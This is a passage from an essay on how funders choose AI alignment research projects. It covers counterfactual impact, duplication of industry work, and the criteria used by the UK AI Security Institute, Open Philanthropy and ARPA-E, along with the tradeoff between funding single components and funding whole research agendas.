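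Funders may also pay for what industry would build anyway. The counterfactual share is meant to prevent this, but nobody can observe it directly, and applicants have an incentive to see their work as unique. ARPA-E's critics have made the same complaint. According to Goldstein et al. (2020), the White House proposed abolishing the agency in a budget proposal, claiming that private companies were better placed to finance disruptive energy research. Goldstein et al. reply that studies from various European countries have generally found that public research grants do not replace private research spending.

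That evidence is of limited help in alignment because such studies measure whether private research spending falls when the government pays for research. They don't show whether a rival would soon have built the same tool. The risk of duplication is also highest for the components with the most obvious users, because AI companies have large budgets and their own reasons to want better proof tools and more obedient chatbots. ARIA acted on this concern when it cancelled its machine-learning work and moved the money to its toolkit.

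Industry's version of a component may still be worse for the public. A company can keep a tool private, or build one that finds the failures its customers complain about and ignores rare ones. A grant then adds openness or a focus on safety, and a funder should include only the value of that addition in v.

### What funders ask for now

Funders' published criteria include some of these considerations, but rarely all. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an international fund for alignment research launched in 2025. Reviewers of initial applications ask whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. None of these five criteria covers what a project would leave behind if the larger plan failed. The closest is "actionable", which requires tangible outputs and a route to practical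 use.

The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team reports on its milestones. This gives the funder regular chances to stop funding, but it may encourage teams to promise milestones they know they can reach. The coalition behind the fund includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so some likely users of the results are helping to pay for them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, and the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

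Another of the institute's programmes, which offers grants of up to £200,000, does consider the counterfactual. My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, a notice for applicants, says proposals should be for research that would not otherwise happen.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) set aside about $40 million and listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy especially favoured using a model's internal activity to estimate the probability of rare misbehaviour. This is close to one part of ARC's plan, and applicants could work on it without accepting the rest. The call also noted that interpretability methods had rarely beaten methods that ignore a model's internals, and asked for work on useful, realistic tasks. It set a high bar for "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. It was therefore easier to write an application for one promising component than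 for a complete but unproven agenda.

ARPA-E shows that a funder can take more risk when selecting projects. In a later working paper, Goldstein and Kearney found that its programme directors tend to choose proposals that expert reviewers disagree about, and also seem to prefer those that reviewers call creative. Neither preference led to a significant loss in short-term performance. The agency accepts this risk at the start but is willing to cut projects later.

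The Alignment Project's grants average about £450,000, which is enough for a component but rarely for a whole agenda. A funder of components can estimate their standalone value without judging the whole plan, and it doesn't lose everything when one plan fails. But some parts have almost no value outside their agenda. ARC's mathematical definition of good behaviour would be essential to its plan but nearly useless to anyone without a way to train towards it. If every funder judges components only by their standalone value, nobody will pay for parts like that.
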